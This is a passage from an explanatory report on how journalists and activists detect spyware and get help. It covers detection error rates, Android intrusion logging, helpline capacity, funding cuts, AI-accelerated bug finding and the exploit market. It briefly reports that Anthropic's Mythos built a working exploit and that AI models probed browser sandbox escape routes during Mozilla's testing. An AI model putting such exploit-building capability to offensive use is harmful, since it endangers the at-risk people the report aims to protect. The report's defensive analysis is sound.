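| False alarms | About 10 | 5 |
| Share of "clean" phones that are infected | 1.7% | 29% |
| Share of flagged phones that are clean | 29% | 1.6% |

Even after a clean result, the chance that the reporter's phone is infected would be more than one in four. The real figure could be higher or lower, but whatever the exact numbers, a clean result provides the least reassurance to the people who most want it.

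The 60% would also vary from phone to phone. It falls as logs disappear, which is a serious problem when the alert comes months after the attack. If the reporter's result is clean, she should still follow most of the advice for people with a confirmed infection.

### Confirmation by a second laboratory

When a check finds something, the laboratory often sends its work to another for independent analysis. In Serbia, Citizen Lab and Amnesty International's Security Lab each confirmed findings by SHARE. Amnesty International's *Digital Forensic Support* describes a partnership program, begun in 2023, in which the Security Lab and six other organizations verify cases and share information about new threats. The six include Access Now, Human Rights Watch and Reporters Without Borders.

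The table shows why a second examination is worth the effort. When a laboratory screens activists in general, 29% of the phones it flags are clean. If a second laboratory had the same 1% false alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 0.1 of the 10 false alarms would remain. The real improvement is probably smaller, because laboratories share indicators and tools and may examine the same copy of the data. If a shared list wrongly includes a harmless server, both could flag the same clean phone. A second examination also can't recover logs that the phone had already overwritten.

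### What follows

Citizen Lab's guidance for people who received spyware warnings from WhatsApp says that replacing the phone is the only way to be certain that an infection is no longer active. The reporter should keep the old phone switched off in a safe place, since a court or another examiner may need it. She should change her passwords after she gets the new phone, because spyware on the old one could capture the new passwords as she types them. If she can't afford a replacement, the other steps still help, but the infection may remain.

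She also has to warn her sources. It is difficult to tell what an intruder took without forensic analysis, so it is safest to assume they could read everything on the phone. The dates of the infection don't narrow this down much, because spyware can read old messages as well as new ones. She should start with the people who would be in most danger if exposed, and contact them without using the old phone. Citizen Lab recommends that relatives and close collaborators have their phones checked too.

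Access Now's helpline does not give legal advice. It strongly recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting an attack to the authorities, since a complaint could reveal to a government attacker what the victim knows. Legal action is also slow. Criminal complaints over the Serbian phones that Amnesty International examined in 2024 were still pending when SHARE published its 2026 findings.

The victim decides whether to publish a case. Access Now does not reveal who it has helped without explicit consent, and it asks people not to mention the helpline publicly in connection with technical advice. Publishing a case can alert others with the same enemies, but it can also show a vendor which of its traces investigators can find. Victims face this decision at a bad time, when they have just learned that a stranger may have been listening to them at home. Barrueto (2026), in *New partnership combines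 digital safety and mental health support*, announced that the helpline had partnered with Vita Activa to offer activists psychological support as well.

### The teams and their workload

Al-Maskati said in May 2026 that the helpline had 25 staff and that Access Now had frozen hiring. The helpline works in English, Arabic, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Tagalog and Ukrainian. An undated staff manual, Access Now's *Acknowledging report*, describes three eight-hour shifts run from Manila, Tunis and San José in Costa Rica. If a message goes unanswered for 60 minutes, the shift leaders get an alert. Al-Maskati calls the service the only global helpline for civil society that operates around the clock.

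According to Surfshark's *Featuring*, an interview with Al-Maskati, the helpline received more than 4,000 requests in 2024. That is about 11 a day, or 160 a year for each of today's 25 staff. The work per request varies widely, from recovering a stolen social media account to a full spyware investigation. The helpline once had 50,000 requests at the same time, more than 12 years' worth at the 2024 rate, when people in a country with protests and an internet shutdown shared a template message asking it for help.

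Demand rose again in August 2026, when Apple sent alerts to users in 110 countries. Gizmodo's *Apple Is Sending Out a Huge Wave of Spyware Warnings* reports that a record number of people contacted Access Now, about 30% to 40% more than after a typical round of alerts. A senior researcher at Citizen Lab called the scale and geographic spread of people's public posts about the alerts "pretty unprecedented". Some of the increase may be because Apple now shows alerts on the Lock Screen, where people are less likely to miss them.

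The helpline also has fewer places to send people. Al-Maskati says that at least six other help desks disappeared after cuts in US funding, and that some of their former staff asked Access Now to take over open cases.

The two-hour target covers only the first reply. Access Now warns that vetting and analysis "can take some time" but gives no typical figure, so the reporter can't know in advance how long a result will take. Preventive work is slower, and Al-Maskati says assessing an organization's risks and advising it sometimes takes six or seven months.

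Amnesty International's Security Lab closed its forensic service to requests from the public on April 2, 2025, citing a lack of capacity. It called the closure temporary, but the notice was still on its website in July 2026. MVT's documentation still refers people to the lab. The lab continues to work on cases with its partners, and Amnesty International runs a fellowship that trains technologists to examine devices in their own communities.

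Citizen Lab is not a general helpline. It accepts cases from civil society that fit its research and may refer other people to partners.

Local groups can be the easiest to reach, and Serbia's experience suggests that they can learn to do much of the checking themselves. When two people there received Apple alerts in 2023, SHARE arranged for others to help check the phones, according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2023). By 2026 SHARE was finding infections itself and foreign laboratories were confirming them. Its staff speak the language and can examine a phone without sending its owner abroad. But they are exposed to the same attackers, and *A Privacy Nightmare* (Perkov, Milošević and colleagues, 2025) counts SHARE's team among the people affected by spyware abuse in Serbia.

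Most national helplines don't specialize in detecting spyware. Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in cases involving minors flags urgent child online safety crisis* (2026) reports 3,012 new complaints to a Pakistani helpline in 2025 and 2,586 instances of online harassment. A busy helpline like this may have nobody who can examine a phone for Predator spyware.

### Preserving evidence on Android

Examiners have had particular trouble with Android because its ordinary logs are designed to help engineers fix faults. These logs have a fixed size, so new entries soon replace old ones. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) describes a better option, Intrusion Logging, which Google launched in May 2026 with advice from Amnesty's Security Lab. This optional part of Android's Advanced Protection records when someone unlocks the phone, which apps they install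 or remove, what commands the phone receives over a cable, and which internet addresses each app contacts.

About once a day, the phone encrypts these records and sends them to the owner's Google account. Google keeps them for 12 months and says it can't read them. Reporters Without Borders' *New Protection Feature Against Sophisticated Spyware* points out that spyware on the phone can't delete these copies. If police took someone's phone, as they did Slaviša Milanov's, the log could show when they unlocked it and what they installed, even if they later removed the program.

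iVerify tested the feature on a Pixel 10 Pro. Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot, in *Android Intrusion Logs*, report that one download contained nearly 600,000 events from a little more than three weeks. They used a computer to find and remove an app, and the log preserved all 19 commands. They also found gaps. The log doesn't show whether an app came from an official store, and it can miss sites visited in Chrome when the browser looks up their addresses through its own encrypted service. The last 12 to 24 hours may be absent if an examiner downloads the log before the phone has uploaded them.

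Examiners use MVT or similar software to search the log's 600,000 entries for known indicators. The search can miss spyware that nobody has identified. But the log remains available for 12 months, so an examiner who learns of a new spyware server in October can check whether the phone contacted it in March.

The owner has to switch on Intrusion Logging before an attack. Owners who already use Advanced Protection have to switch it on separately. At launch it worked only on Google's Pixel phones with Android 16 or later. Neither Amnesty International nor iVerify knew of an Apple equivalent when they wrote about the feature, and examiners of iPhones still depend on records that Apple designed for other purposes.

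A detailed log can also harm its owner. It may reveal which websites she visited, even in Chrome's private mode, and she can't delete it early, even by closing her account. Google warns that some laws may require people to hand over the decrypted log or their passwords. A reporter who mainly fears remote spyware should probably turn logging on, but one who expects police to force her to unlock her phone should talk to a helpline first.

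### AI in casework

Access Now's helpline does not use AI on its cases. Al-Maskati told Kriesel that its internal policy allows staff to have AI summarize a public article, but that giving AI a private request to translate or summarize is "a red line". The main concern is that people would stop trusting the helpline if they knew it used AI to analyze what they sent. The helpline therefore has no results showing whether AI would make its work faster or more accurate. Other laboratories set their own rules. MVT compares records with a list, which doesn't require an AI model.

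Refusing AI makes it harder for the helpline to help people who write in a language no staff member speaks. Staff ask whether the person knows another language or look for a local group that can help, but at least six help desks are gone, so that group may no longer exist. Running a translation model on the helpline's own computers would address part of the objection to AI, because messages wouldn't go to an outside company. It wouldn't necessarily satisfy a dissident who doesn't want any AI system to process the message.

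A different weakness of automated malware analysis is that it can be too suspicious. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) tested a system that runs Android apps and monitors what they do. Among harmless apps with features resembling malware, it gave a clear verdict to only 32%, and to only 22% when a person also operated the apps during the test. VPNs, internet calling apps and camera apps legitimately ask for much of the access that spyware needs. The test apps were chosen to be difficult, so these results don't give an error rate for all apps. But activists often rely on VPNs and calling apps, and an examiner who trusted such verdicts could frighten many people whose phones were clean. The study concludes that borderline apps would probably need manual inspection.

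Software can sort log entries and match them with known indicators without any information about the person who reported the suspected intrusion. Other steps depend on someone she trusts. Someone who knows her circle can confirm her identity, and someone has to explain what she is agreeing to before she hands over her data. If the examiner finds traces from one night in March, he or she will then need to ask where she was and whom she met. She may be unwilling to tell a stranger, let alone type the answer into a machine.

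## Free security services and who pays for them

An examiner can tell the reporter what happened to one phone, but her newsroom still needs someone to close old accounts, set up everyone's security keys and answer questions the following month. It probably can't afford to hire anyone. This basic work matters more as attacks become automated, because fixing known flaws and changing leaked passwords can make a cheap attack unprofitable. Several services do some of this work for free, but the hands-on ones reach only hundreds of groups, and much of the public money for this field disappeared in 2025.

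### Volunteers and students

Through the Cyber Builders program, security professionals from private companies help nonprofits for free. Protect.ngo, the Geneva organization called the CyberPeace Institute until 2026, runs the program. A nonprofit requests a "mission" on the program's website, such as a security assessment or help recovering from an incident, and staff match it with a vetted volunteer. Stéphane Duguin, who heads Protect.ngo, told Xarxanet, a Catalan news site for nonprofits, that more than 1,800 volunteers had helped over 700 organizations. Protect.ngo told Horan, Stoop and Feldhusen (2026), in *The Unspoken Guardians of the Internet*, that companies readily lend their employees because these nonprofits could never have become paying customers.

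Each group gets very little volunteer time. The CyberPeace Institute's *2024 CyberPeace Builders Annual Report* counts 2,442 volunteer hours and 409 nonprofits, or about six hours each. These may be running totals, because Paris Peace Forum's *CyberPeace Builders* had counted nearly 2,000 hours and more than 300 NGOs since the program began in 2021. If so, the average group had received only six hours of help in three years. In that time, a volunteer could set up security keys for a newsroom of twelve but couldn't monitor its accounts for suspicious logins.

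Language is another limit. Duguin says the program offers support in 38 languages, but English dominates. French, Spanish and Hindi come next, with fewer than 80 active volunteers each, and every other language has fewer. A dissident group may also hesitate to show its accounts to an employee of a large foreign company, even one whom Protect.ngo has vetted.

At university cybersecurity clinics, as at law school legal clinics, students help clients under a teacher's supervision. Groups apply directly to a clinic, and the work usually has to fit into a semester. UC Berkeley set up its Citizen Clinic in 2018 for organizations at risk of politically motivated attacks, but many clinics mainly serve schools, local governments and charities near their campus. Google supports selected American colleges with up to $1 million each, according to Granted AI's *Google Cybersecurity Clinics Fund*.

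Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio have their own volunteer corps. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) counts them among the programs that together have deployed thousands of volunteers. State teams like these mostly help cities and schools in an emergency, and an exiled newsroom in Berlin or Nairobi can't use them.

### Shared warnings

NGO-ISAC is an organization whose members warn each other about attacks. ISAC stands for "information sharing and analysis center", a model that banks have used since the 1990s. If one think tank reports the address of a fake login page, other members can block it. Civic Tech Field Guide's *NGO-ISAC* (2026) puts membership at more than 400, including human rights organizations, foundations and environmental groups. Somebody has to read the warnings and act on them, so membership is more useful to a foundation with IT staff than to a newsroom without any.

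The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet every day and sends network owners free reports about exposed or infected machines. More than 9,000 owners receive them, according to the Internet Society Foundation, a funder of internet projects worldwide. The reports can reveal the kind of outdated internet-facing service that AI-run attacks have exploited. But only groups with servers or an office network can benefit, and many high-risk groups work entirely on personal phones and commercial email. In August 2026, Shadowserver announced in its *News & Insights* that Google's charitable arm would fund training and hands-on support for public-serving organizations in Central and Eastern Europe, especially Ukraine.

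Organizations can use Quad9 without applying. It is a free service that looks up which server a web address belongs to and blocks known malicious addresses. Anyone can select it in the network settings of a phone or computer. It won't block a phishing address that an attacker created that morning for one reporter.

### Emergency grants

The Digital Defenders Partnership, a grantmaker for human rights defenders, offers up to €5,000 to people facing digital threats or attacks. Its *Incident Emergency Fund* describes an earlier version of the grant, worth up to €10,000, which covered up to four months of costs such as replacing stolen equipment. The partnership aimed to answer within two weeks but warned that its workload was causing delays.

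According to GFMD's *Open call for Incident Emergency Fund*, applicants in 2023 did not need to be legally registered, so even an informal group of dissidents could apply. Applications had to be in English, Spanish, French or Portuguese. The fund gave priority to journalists, environmental and land defenders, and women's and LGBTQ groups.

The fund paid for responses to attacks and gave "no preventive support", according to ECPMF's *Resources to support journalist safety in Europe*, a guide from a press freedom center. The Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that the US government finances, also has an emergency fund, which is listed on fundsforNGOs as excluding long-term projects and efforts to build a group's security skills. A newsroom may therefore find it easier to get a new laptop after a break-in than help to prevent one. In 2025 the Digital Defenders Partnership did offer up to €15,000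 for a year of longer-term work, according to fundsforNGOs, but the partnership's website now shows only the emergency grant as open.

Demand for emergency help of all kinds is rising. Civil Rights Defenders' *Emergency Fund support for human rights defenders* (2026) reports that the Swedish group's fund helped 2,302 defenders and family members in 2025, 57% more than the year before, although its funding had fallen.

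### CISA's program for high-risk communities

In 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began a program for "high-risk communities", including journalists and civil society groups. It produced guidance, a list of free tools and a directory of volunteer programs. Anyone can read these without applying, but a group that needs help from a person has to go elsewhere. The *CyberPeace Institute* page in CISA's catalog of free services directs readers to the volunteer program in Geneva, but CISA does not vouch for the effectiveness of the services it lists. The agency does not appear to have published how many groups its own program reached, and it is unclear how much of that program survives.

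The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut funding for the CISA division that works with outside organizations by $62.2 million, or 62%, according to TechTarget. AFCEA, an association for defense and security technology, puts CISA's overall fiscal 2026 budget at about $2.87 billion under temporary spending laws, more than the proposed $2.4 billion.

Still, CISA has pulled back from organizations that aren't central to national security. Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats* (2025) reports executives' concerns that CISA was losing the trust of small businesses and local utilities. MA Council of Nonprofits' *The Alerts Are Getting Quieter* (2026) says many nonprofits had long received scam warnings, guidance for organizations without an IT department, and other government help without signing up for it. CISA continues to issue warnings, including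 a recent alert on AI hacking tools.

### How many groups go without

No one appears to have published a count of high-risk organizations, so an estimate of unmet need has to start from another figure. One possible minimum is the roughly 3,400 websites in Cloudflare's Project Galileo, which includes only groups that sought out the service.

Counting the people supported can give a larger estimate of the number of groups. EEAS's *ProtectDefenders.eu Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, says that the EU's program for human rights defenders has supported more than 97,000 of them in ten years. They represent 9,700 groups if the average group contains ten such people, or 19,400 if it contains five.

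According to Horan and colleagues, Cyber Builders supported about 645 organizations in 2025. Not all of them are high-risk, since the program also helps food banks and women's shelters (Wentworth, 2026, *The Organizations on the Front Lines of a Safer Internet*). The last column of the table assumes that half are high-risk.

| Assumed number of high-risk groups | Basis | Share reached if all 645 are high-risk | Share reached if half are |
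|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | One group per Project Galileo site | 19% | 9% |
| 9,700 | 97,000 defenders, ten per group | 7% | 3% |
| 19,400 | 97,000 defenders, five per group | 3% | 2% |

These estimates could be too high or too low. The 97,000 may include people who received support more than once, and some are no longer in danger, but many people at risk have never heard of the EU program. The 645 could also be a running total, in which case fewer groups get help in any one year. Other services reach groups that Cyber Builders doesn't. If NGO-ISAC's 400 members were all high-risk and none were among the 645, the two programs together would reach about 11% of 9,700 groups, or less than a third of 3,400.

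Horan and colleagues say a commercial firm would charge $3,000 to $10,000 for a basic security assessment. At those rates, assessing 9,700 groups once would cost between $29 million and $97 million, not including the cost of fixing any problems found. Volunteers could do the assessments for less.

### The Common Good Cyber Fund

Britain and Canada announced the Common Good Cyber Fund in June 2025 to support nonprofits that do security work for the public. The fund aims to spend $50 million a year in the long term, according to Help Net Security's *Common Good Cyber Fund launches to support nonprofits protecting the internet*. The Internet Society Foundation, which distributes the money, made six pilot grants in late 2025 worth $1.9 million in total. Between June and August 2026, the foundation took applications for about 15 two-year grants worth at least another $3.5 million in total. That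 is at least $1.75 million a year, or 3.5% of the long-term target.

The donors are the governments of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, along with Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Internet Society. Global Affairs Canada's *Common Good Cyber Fund*, a government spending record, shows that Canada is contributing $5 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, between December 2025 and March 2030, or a little over $1 million a year.

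An exiled newsroom can't apply to the fund for its own security, because the money goes to organizations that protect others. In the pilot, Access Now received $400,000 for its helpline and other work, and the CyberPeace Institute received $300,000, mainly for its volunteer program. The other $1.2 million went to organizations that mostly maintain shared defenses. They include Shadowserver and the group behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that many websites need to encrypt their traffic. High-risk groups benefit from this work as everyone online does, but it doesn't give them someone to contact for help.

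Only invited organizations could apply for the pilot grants. Four of the six recipients belong to the seven-member secretariat of the initiative behind the fund, as listed by the Internet Society (2025). One of the four, the Global Cyber Alliance, also chairs the fund's advisory committee. These are well-known organizations in a small field, so the overlap does not prove favoritism. The grants from the 2026 call will show whether a small help desk in a city such as Tunis or Manila can also get funding.

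Private funders have focused on exposing spyware and suing the companies that make it. In 2022 Apple pledged $10 million, through a fund established by the Ford Foundation, for organizations that investigate and prevent highly targeted attacks. The Digital Freedom Fund pays for lawsuits over digital rights, including some about spyware. Its *summer 2025 update on new grants* (2025) reports a record 73 applications in one round, up from 59 in an earlier one. This work may eventually reduce the number of attacks, but it doesn't secure civil society organizations' email in the meantime.

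### What the US cuts removed

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main US foreign aid agency. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) counts more than 1,600 canceled US grants for democracy, human rights and related work, worth over $14 billion. The canceled grants included 97% of USAID's awards in this field and 51% of the State Department's.

Only a small part of that $14 billion can have been for digital security. *Crisis in Journalism* (2025), from Internews, a nonprofit that supports media abroad, reports that Congress approved $271.5 million for the narrower category of independent media and the free flow of information in fiscal 2024. Internews expected the vast majority of such funding to disappear. About $150 million of it directly supported journalism, and the remaining $121.5 million covered freedom of expression, technology policy and digital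 rights, which often overlap with security work. No public total for digital security appears to exist. If a tenth of that remainder paid for it, which is a guess, the loss would be about $12 million a year, or seven times what the Common Good Cyber Fund's 2026 call provides.

Larger figures for canceled cybersecurity aid mostly cover work other than protecting civil society organizations. The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* reports that USAID ended more than $175 million in cybersecurity programs, which helped partner countries strengthen their defenses and build secure internet infrastructure.

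Among the effects on civil society, *100 Days of Trump* (Jahangir, 2025) reports the closure of the Civic Defenders Initiative, the successor to an Internews project called Greater Internet Freedom. According to a former employee, digital security work in some countries had effectively begun with that earlier project. Jahangir also cites a survey in which 71% of digital rights organizations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and similar regions had scaled back their programs by April 2025. In another survey, nearly 35% of affected African groups had laid off staff.

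Access Now's *How U.S. funding cuts expose civil society to digital attacks* notes that the organization had never taken US government money for its programs, which helps explain why its helpline outlasted other help desks. European governments were not replacing the lost US funding. Britain, the Netherlands and France had announced aid cuts of their own. Britain and the Netherlands also donate to the Common Good Cyber Fund.

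The courts have reversed at least one cut. According to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026), a federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the US Agency for Global Media had unlawfully terminated the Open Technology Fund's grant, and that the fund must receive $43.5 million. This money supports tools for evading censorship as well as security, and the ruling can't bring back any trainers who found other jobs during the case.

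### Why security budgets stay small

Project grants made security hard to fund even before the cuts, partly because donors often limit how much of a grant can go to overhead, the general costs of running an organization. Suppose a newsroom gets $100,000 for an 18-month investigation and may spend 10% on overhead. That $10,000 has to cover rent, accounting, insurance and computers. The newsroom can afford $720 for security keys, but a specialist working one day a week might cost $15,000 over the 18 months. The funding also stops when the investigation ends, even though people hostile to the newsroom may have just read the results.

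Donors also find it easier to pay for tools than for people. A software license has a fixed price and is easy to count in a report to the board, while an employee still needs a salary after the grant runs out. But tools often go unused. A volunteer engineer told Microsoft that some NGOs he helped hadn't turned on free security features in products they already had. Cleaveland argues that free tools and AI credits are not enough without hands-on support, and cites a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security program as those working alone. Cleaveland has an interest in this conclusion because she chairs the clinics' consortium, but the example from Microsoft, which sells software, supports the same point.

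Nonprofits share some of the responsibility. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, most don't budget for serious security until someone has targeted them. Emergency grants encourage this by paying only after something has gone wrong. The Common Good Cyber Fund's pilot grants were better in this respect. The CyberPeace Institute's grant was for general operating support, and a grant to an association of incident response teams paid for a new project manager.

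### Whether the services reduce harm

No published evaluation appears to have measured whether any of these services reduced break-ins or the resulting harm. The closest is a study by Horan and colleagues, commissioned by the Common Good Cyber initiative, which estimates the economic value of several organizations that belong to the initiative or receive its money. It values Access Now's helpline at $15 million by multiplying 10,000 cases by an assumed ten hours each, at $150 an hour. This is roughly what the same work would cost commercially, and it counts every case equally, regardless of what the helpline achieved.

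The study also credits Access Now's campaigns against internet shutdowns with avoiding $1.23 billion in losses, but those losses are unrelated to intrusions. The sum is exactly three times the cost of a five-day shutdown in Kazakhstan. The study seems to have used that cost for Kazakhstan, Gambia and Sudan alike, although Gambia's economy is roughly a hundredth the size of Kazakhstan's.

Duguin says Cyber Builders volunteers delivered services worth $9.5 million in 2025, while Horan and colleagues estimate $1.9 million to $6.4 million. Duguin's figure comes to about $14,700 for each of 645 organizations. At the six hours per group recorded earlier, that would be nearly $2,500 an hour, so either the volunteers gave far more time in 2025 or the estimate uses very high prices.

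Evidence is lacking partly because break-ins are too rare to measure in a small program. Suppose 5% of unassisted groups suffer a serious breach each year and a service cuts this to 2.5%. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 900 groups with the service and 900 without it, more than twice as many as Cyber Builders has ever helped. A smaller study could instead count unpatched devices and accounts without a second login factor. Since these programs can't help everyone at once, they could choose at random which applicants to help first and compare them six months later with those still waiting.

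## Reducing the supply of exploits and spyware

The free services reach only hundreds of groups, but a phone maker that fixes a flaw protects everyone whose phone installs the update, including dissidents who have never heard of a helpline. Putting a spyware company out of business would also protect them. Since early 2026, AI has greatly sped up the search for flaws. Lawsuits and sanctions against spyware companies have had much less visible effect.

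### What AI search has found

In 2025 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 of them for a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, which means that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. AI search also found a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one.

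Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome versions released in June 2026, more than the 1,036 it fixed in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026). Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company uses its Gemini models to find flaws, sort them by urgency and write patches.

Later versions contained fewer fixes. Version 156 had 353 in October (Arghire, 2026, *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*), and version 158 had 204 four weeks later (Arntz, 2026, *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*). Google may be running out of flaws that its tools can find, but it may also be including fewer fixes in each version because it now releases versions more often.

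These totals overstate how much spyware vendors have lost. Browsers run each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the program, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page, another to escape the sandbox and often more to control the phone. Mozilla says a single serious bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, and it generally doesn't check whether a bug would work in a real attack. iVerify argues that AI has made bugs easier to find but no easier to exploit on iPhones, because the techniques needed are still secret. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) warns against assuming that a cheap bug report means a cheap exploit.

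That barrier may not last. Mythos has already built a working exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, although this is far from a complete zero-click attack on a phone.

Makers can also redesign software so that a whole class of flaws is no longer useful to attackers. Mozilla's engineers found in the logs of their AI searches that the models had repeatedly tried one route out of the sandbox and failed because an earlier design change had closed it. Apple built the iPhone 17 with a defense against memory errors, the kind of flaw behind most of Chrome's October fixes. A comment on *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Apple's promise to give a thousand of these phones to civil society organizations for people at risk.

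### When defenders come out ahead

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that cheap searching will finally let defenders find them all. In the past, an attacker could spend months looking for one flaw while the software's maker had to protect millions of lines of code. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that human experts can discover but Mythos cannot.

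But spyware vendors can use AI to search for flaws too. If a vendor finds *S* flaws in a year and the phone's maker independently finds and fixes a share *r* of them, the vendor still has *S* × (1 − *r*) unfixed flaws. The maker is better off than before only if *r* rises enough to offset the growth in *S*.

Before AI, *r* was probably small. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of them in a year. Apart from this estimate, the numbers in the table are invented. In it, AI raises the vendor's yearly finds from 10 to 100.

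| Situation | Flaws the vendor finds | Share the maker also finds | Flaws the vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 6% | 9.4 |
| Only the vendor uses AI | 100 | 6% | 94 |
| Both use AI | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Both use AI | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Both use AI | 100 | 95% | 5 |

A maker that found 60% of the vendor's flaws would have improved tenfold but would still be worse off than before. It would need to find slightly over 90% of them to break even.

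Two experiments give some idea of how often different searches find the same flaw. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on flaws that other AI systems had discovered in real software. Across all runs, the models found most of these flaws again, but no single run found nearly as many. Running a model four times instead of once found about 12 to 20 more flaws, and spreading the runs across different models helped further because the models missed different flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), the best of three models found only two of six flaws connected with Mythos, even though the researchers had told it which file to examine.

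The overlap therefore depends heavily on how much the maker searches. A company such as Apple or Google can afford to run many models repeatedly. It can also read source code that outsiders may not have and search new code before releasing it, as Mozilla plans to do. However, neither experiment tested flaws discovered by people, and a vendor can employ experts to look where the maker's AI is weak.

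Defenders also benefit when an attack needs several flaws at once. If it needs three, and the software maker has an independent 50% chance of finding and fixing each, the attack still works only 12.5% of the time. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-days used in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), describes several attacks that relied on three or more flaws. But a spyware vendor with spare flaws can replace one that has been patched, so defenders gain less against such a vendor.

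Mozilla's claim that flaws are finite holds only for code that doesn't change. Each new feature can bring new flaws, so software makers reduce the total only if they remove flaws faster than they add them. Mozilla also acknowledges a risk that AI-written code will become too complicated for people to understand.

### Delays in fixing and updating

Attackers can exploit a flaw until the software's maker fixes it, even if defenders also know about it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, 2026, the company had disclosed 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. They had patched 75 of them, or 14%, partly because many of the reports were recent. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, so the backlog was likely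 to grow.

Mozilla coped better because it could assign more than 100 people to its own code. But phones and messaging apps contain a lot of open-source software, so Apple and Google also depend partly on volunteers.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organization's security flaws as a queue. If AI finds 100 a month and staff can fix 60, the backlog reaches 480 after a year. The list of unfixed flaws then becomes worth stealing. Charrier and colleagues describe an espionage campaign linked to China that stole technology companies' internal documents, possibly including source code, which could help the attackers find new zero-days.

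Attackers can study a released patch before users install it. The number of published fixes missing from a device is roughly the number released per day multiplied by the days of delay. Someone who updated Firefox a month late was missing about 25 security fixes at the 2025 rate, but would be missing 423 at the April 2026 rate. To get back to about 25, they would have to update within two days.

Most of those 423 flaws would be useless to an attacker on their own, and they were in the browser before anyone found them. But an attacker with AI can now search all the patches for the few flaws worth exploiting. At least for a while, using AI to find flaws makes people who update promptly safer but may put people who update late in more danger.

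Automatic updates determine how much protection people get if they take no action. A dissident with a cheap Android phone that no longer gets updates gains almost nothing when the phone's maker uses AI to find vulnerabilities. The owners of older iPhones who waited four weeks for Apple's graphics fix would have been more exposed if attackers could have built an exploit from the fix in a day.

### Exploit prices

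Exploit prices should fall if AI makes exploits plentiful and rise if it makes phones harder to attack. The broker Crowdfense, which buys exploits to sell to governments, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, up to $5 million for Android, and $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage, according to Pesoli and colleagues. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports the same maximum offers for iPhones and Android phones. In 2012 *Forbes* estimated that an iPhone exploit cost $100,000 to $250,000. Most of the increase came before AI was good at finding flaws, which suggests that ordinary security work had already made phones much harder to attack. The figures do not yet show a clear effect of AI.

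Advertised prices also differ from what brokers pay. Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defense contractor, stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million, an average of about $160,000 each. The broker had publicly offered as much as $20 million for an exploit. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an online compilation, cites this case and estimates that brokers usually pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. The Williams sale is a poor guide to the usual discount because the exploits were stolen and may not have included a complete attack on a phone.

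At 30% to 70% of its face value, a $7 million offer is worth $2.1 million to $4.9 million. Apple pays researchers up to $2 million for reporting a zero-click attack and says bonuses can raise the total above $5 million. On paper, a researcher with a good exploit can therefore earn about as much by reporting it to Apple as by selling it.

How long an exploit works may matter more than its price. Suppose a vendor pays $5 million for one and its customers use it on 200 people a year. If it works for two years, it costs $12,500 per target. If the phone's maker finds the flaw after three months, the exploit has been used on only 50 people, at $100,000 each. ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google had already shortened the time exploits keep working. A government may still pay $100,000 to read an editor's messages, but it is less likely to pay that much to read those of the newsroom's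 accountant.

### WhatsApp's case against NSO Group

In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group over Pegasus attacks on about 1,400 of its users. A jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the judge found the award excessive, reduced it and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. Including compensation for WhatsApp's costs, the total was about $4.4 million, less than Crowdfense was offering for one iPhone exploit.

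In June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. Meta said it had disrupted new phishing attempts linked to NSO (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected the request on October 16. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the evidence came from one Meta investigator, who said 23 new WhatsApp accounts matched patterns Meta had previously connected with NSO. WhatsApp wouldn't explain how he found them, because vendors could use that information to avoid detection. The judge said WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by withholding details and had not proved its case.

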